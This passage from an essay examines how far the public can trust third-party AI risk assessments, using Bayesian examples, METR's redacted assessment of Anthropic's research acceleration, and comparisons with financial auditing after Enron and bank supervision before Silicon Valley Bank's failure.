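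(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13

If the assessors were careless or friendly to Larkfield, and would miss a crossing 70 percent of the time, the result would be:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34

The report lowers the reader's estimate from 40 to 13 percent in the first case and barely changes it in the second, though the published page could be identical in both. Readers who can see the methods and evidence have some chance of telling which kind of assessor wrote it. Cotra gives this as one of the main reasons to publish as much evidence as possible.

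A developer that can choose its assessors and suppress their reports can weaken the evidence from even honest assessments. Suppose Larkfield hires three of the better assessors, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. If the model has crossed the threshold, the chance that at least one assessor misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A reader who knows about this practice and sees the favourable report should put the chance of a crossing at about 25 percent instead of 13. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping for auditors. A public register of every engagement would also help, because readers could ask about the other two reports.

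METR's November conclusion is easier to trust than Larkfield's bare page. METR said it could share its main conclusions freely, so readers who trust METR can rule out that Anthropic rewrote them. METR's team also had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Assessors who publish a conclusion that contradicts their expectations probably had fairly strong evidence for it.

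Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is plausible, since rivals would gain most from evidence of what had worked. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers therefore have little reason to raise METR's estimate on the assumption that the redacted evidence supports a higher one.

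Anthropic's interests don't show whether the finding is reliable either, because the finding could have both helped and hurt the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. The finding also supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But it suggested that Anthropic had reached a threshold that it had not said it had reached.

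Cotra's standard for evaluators is that outside scientists should have to trust only their honesty, not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra says METR came fairly close to meeting it in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which it published its methods but not its prompts or code. The November assessment did not meet the standard on bottlenecks, where readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

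Cotra also wants companies to publish enough for rivals to copy one another's safety practices, because social and legal obstacles make private sharing difficult. This conflicts only partly with Anthropic's reason for redacting. A redaction policy could let companies publish information that helps competitors be safer, such as how to monitor AI agents, while withholding information that helps them develop AI faster, such as a chart of which research investments succeeded. Some evidence, however, would help competitors in both ways.

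### What supports trust in a financial audit

Investors can read a company's published figures for revenue, debts and cash, and they rely on an auditor to confirm those figures using evidence that stays secret. AI assessors could play a similar role if a report published Larkfield's score, sample sizes and general test method, and the assessors confirmed that these were accurate. Publishing only the assessors' verdict would be more like publishing an audit opinion while keeping the accounts secret.

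Auditors also follow common accounting rules. Two auditors may disagree about a difficult estimate, but both know what counts as revenue. METR and Anthropic had to work out for themselves how to measure research acceleration, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Until assessors agree on their methods, readers of an AI assessment need to see more of the reasoning behind it than investors need to see behind an audit.

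Much of the remaining trust in auditors comes from American laws passed mostly because auditors had once lost that trust. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. The act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required lead audit partners to rotate at least every five years. The law reduced the auditors' conflict of interest but didn't remove it, because companies still pay their own auditors.

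The same act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The board can read the confidential files behind an audit opinion and punish a firm for poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could read METR's unredacted assessment and tell the public whether the evidence supported the conclusion. It would have to compete with the assessors for people who understand AI research and have no stake in a developer.

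Investors can sue auditors who approve false accounts, and bad accounts often come to light when a company runs out of cash. Assessments of catastrophic risk are seldom tested this way. If an assessor puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent a year and the true figure is 10 percent, the year still has a 90 percent chance of passing without one. A developer's customers and investors could therefore keep trusting a poor assessor for a long time.

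Bank examiners keep their ratings secret, but the public has other protections. Banks publish detailed financial reports every quarter, deposit insurance protects most customers if supervisors are wrong, and supervisors can order a bank to change its conduct. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve later concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Depositors could not have known about the findings, so they could not protect themselves or press the supervisors to act.

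An assessor like METR can't order a developer to do anything, so its influence depends on who reads its report and what those readers can do. Brundage and colleagues would give the full, unredacted version to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full November assessment, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Either route would get the evidence about bottlenecks to officials who could act on it without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.
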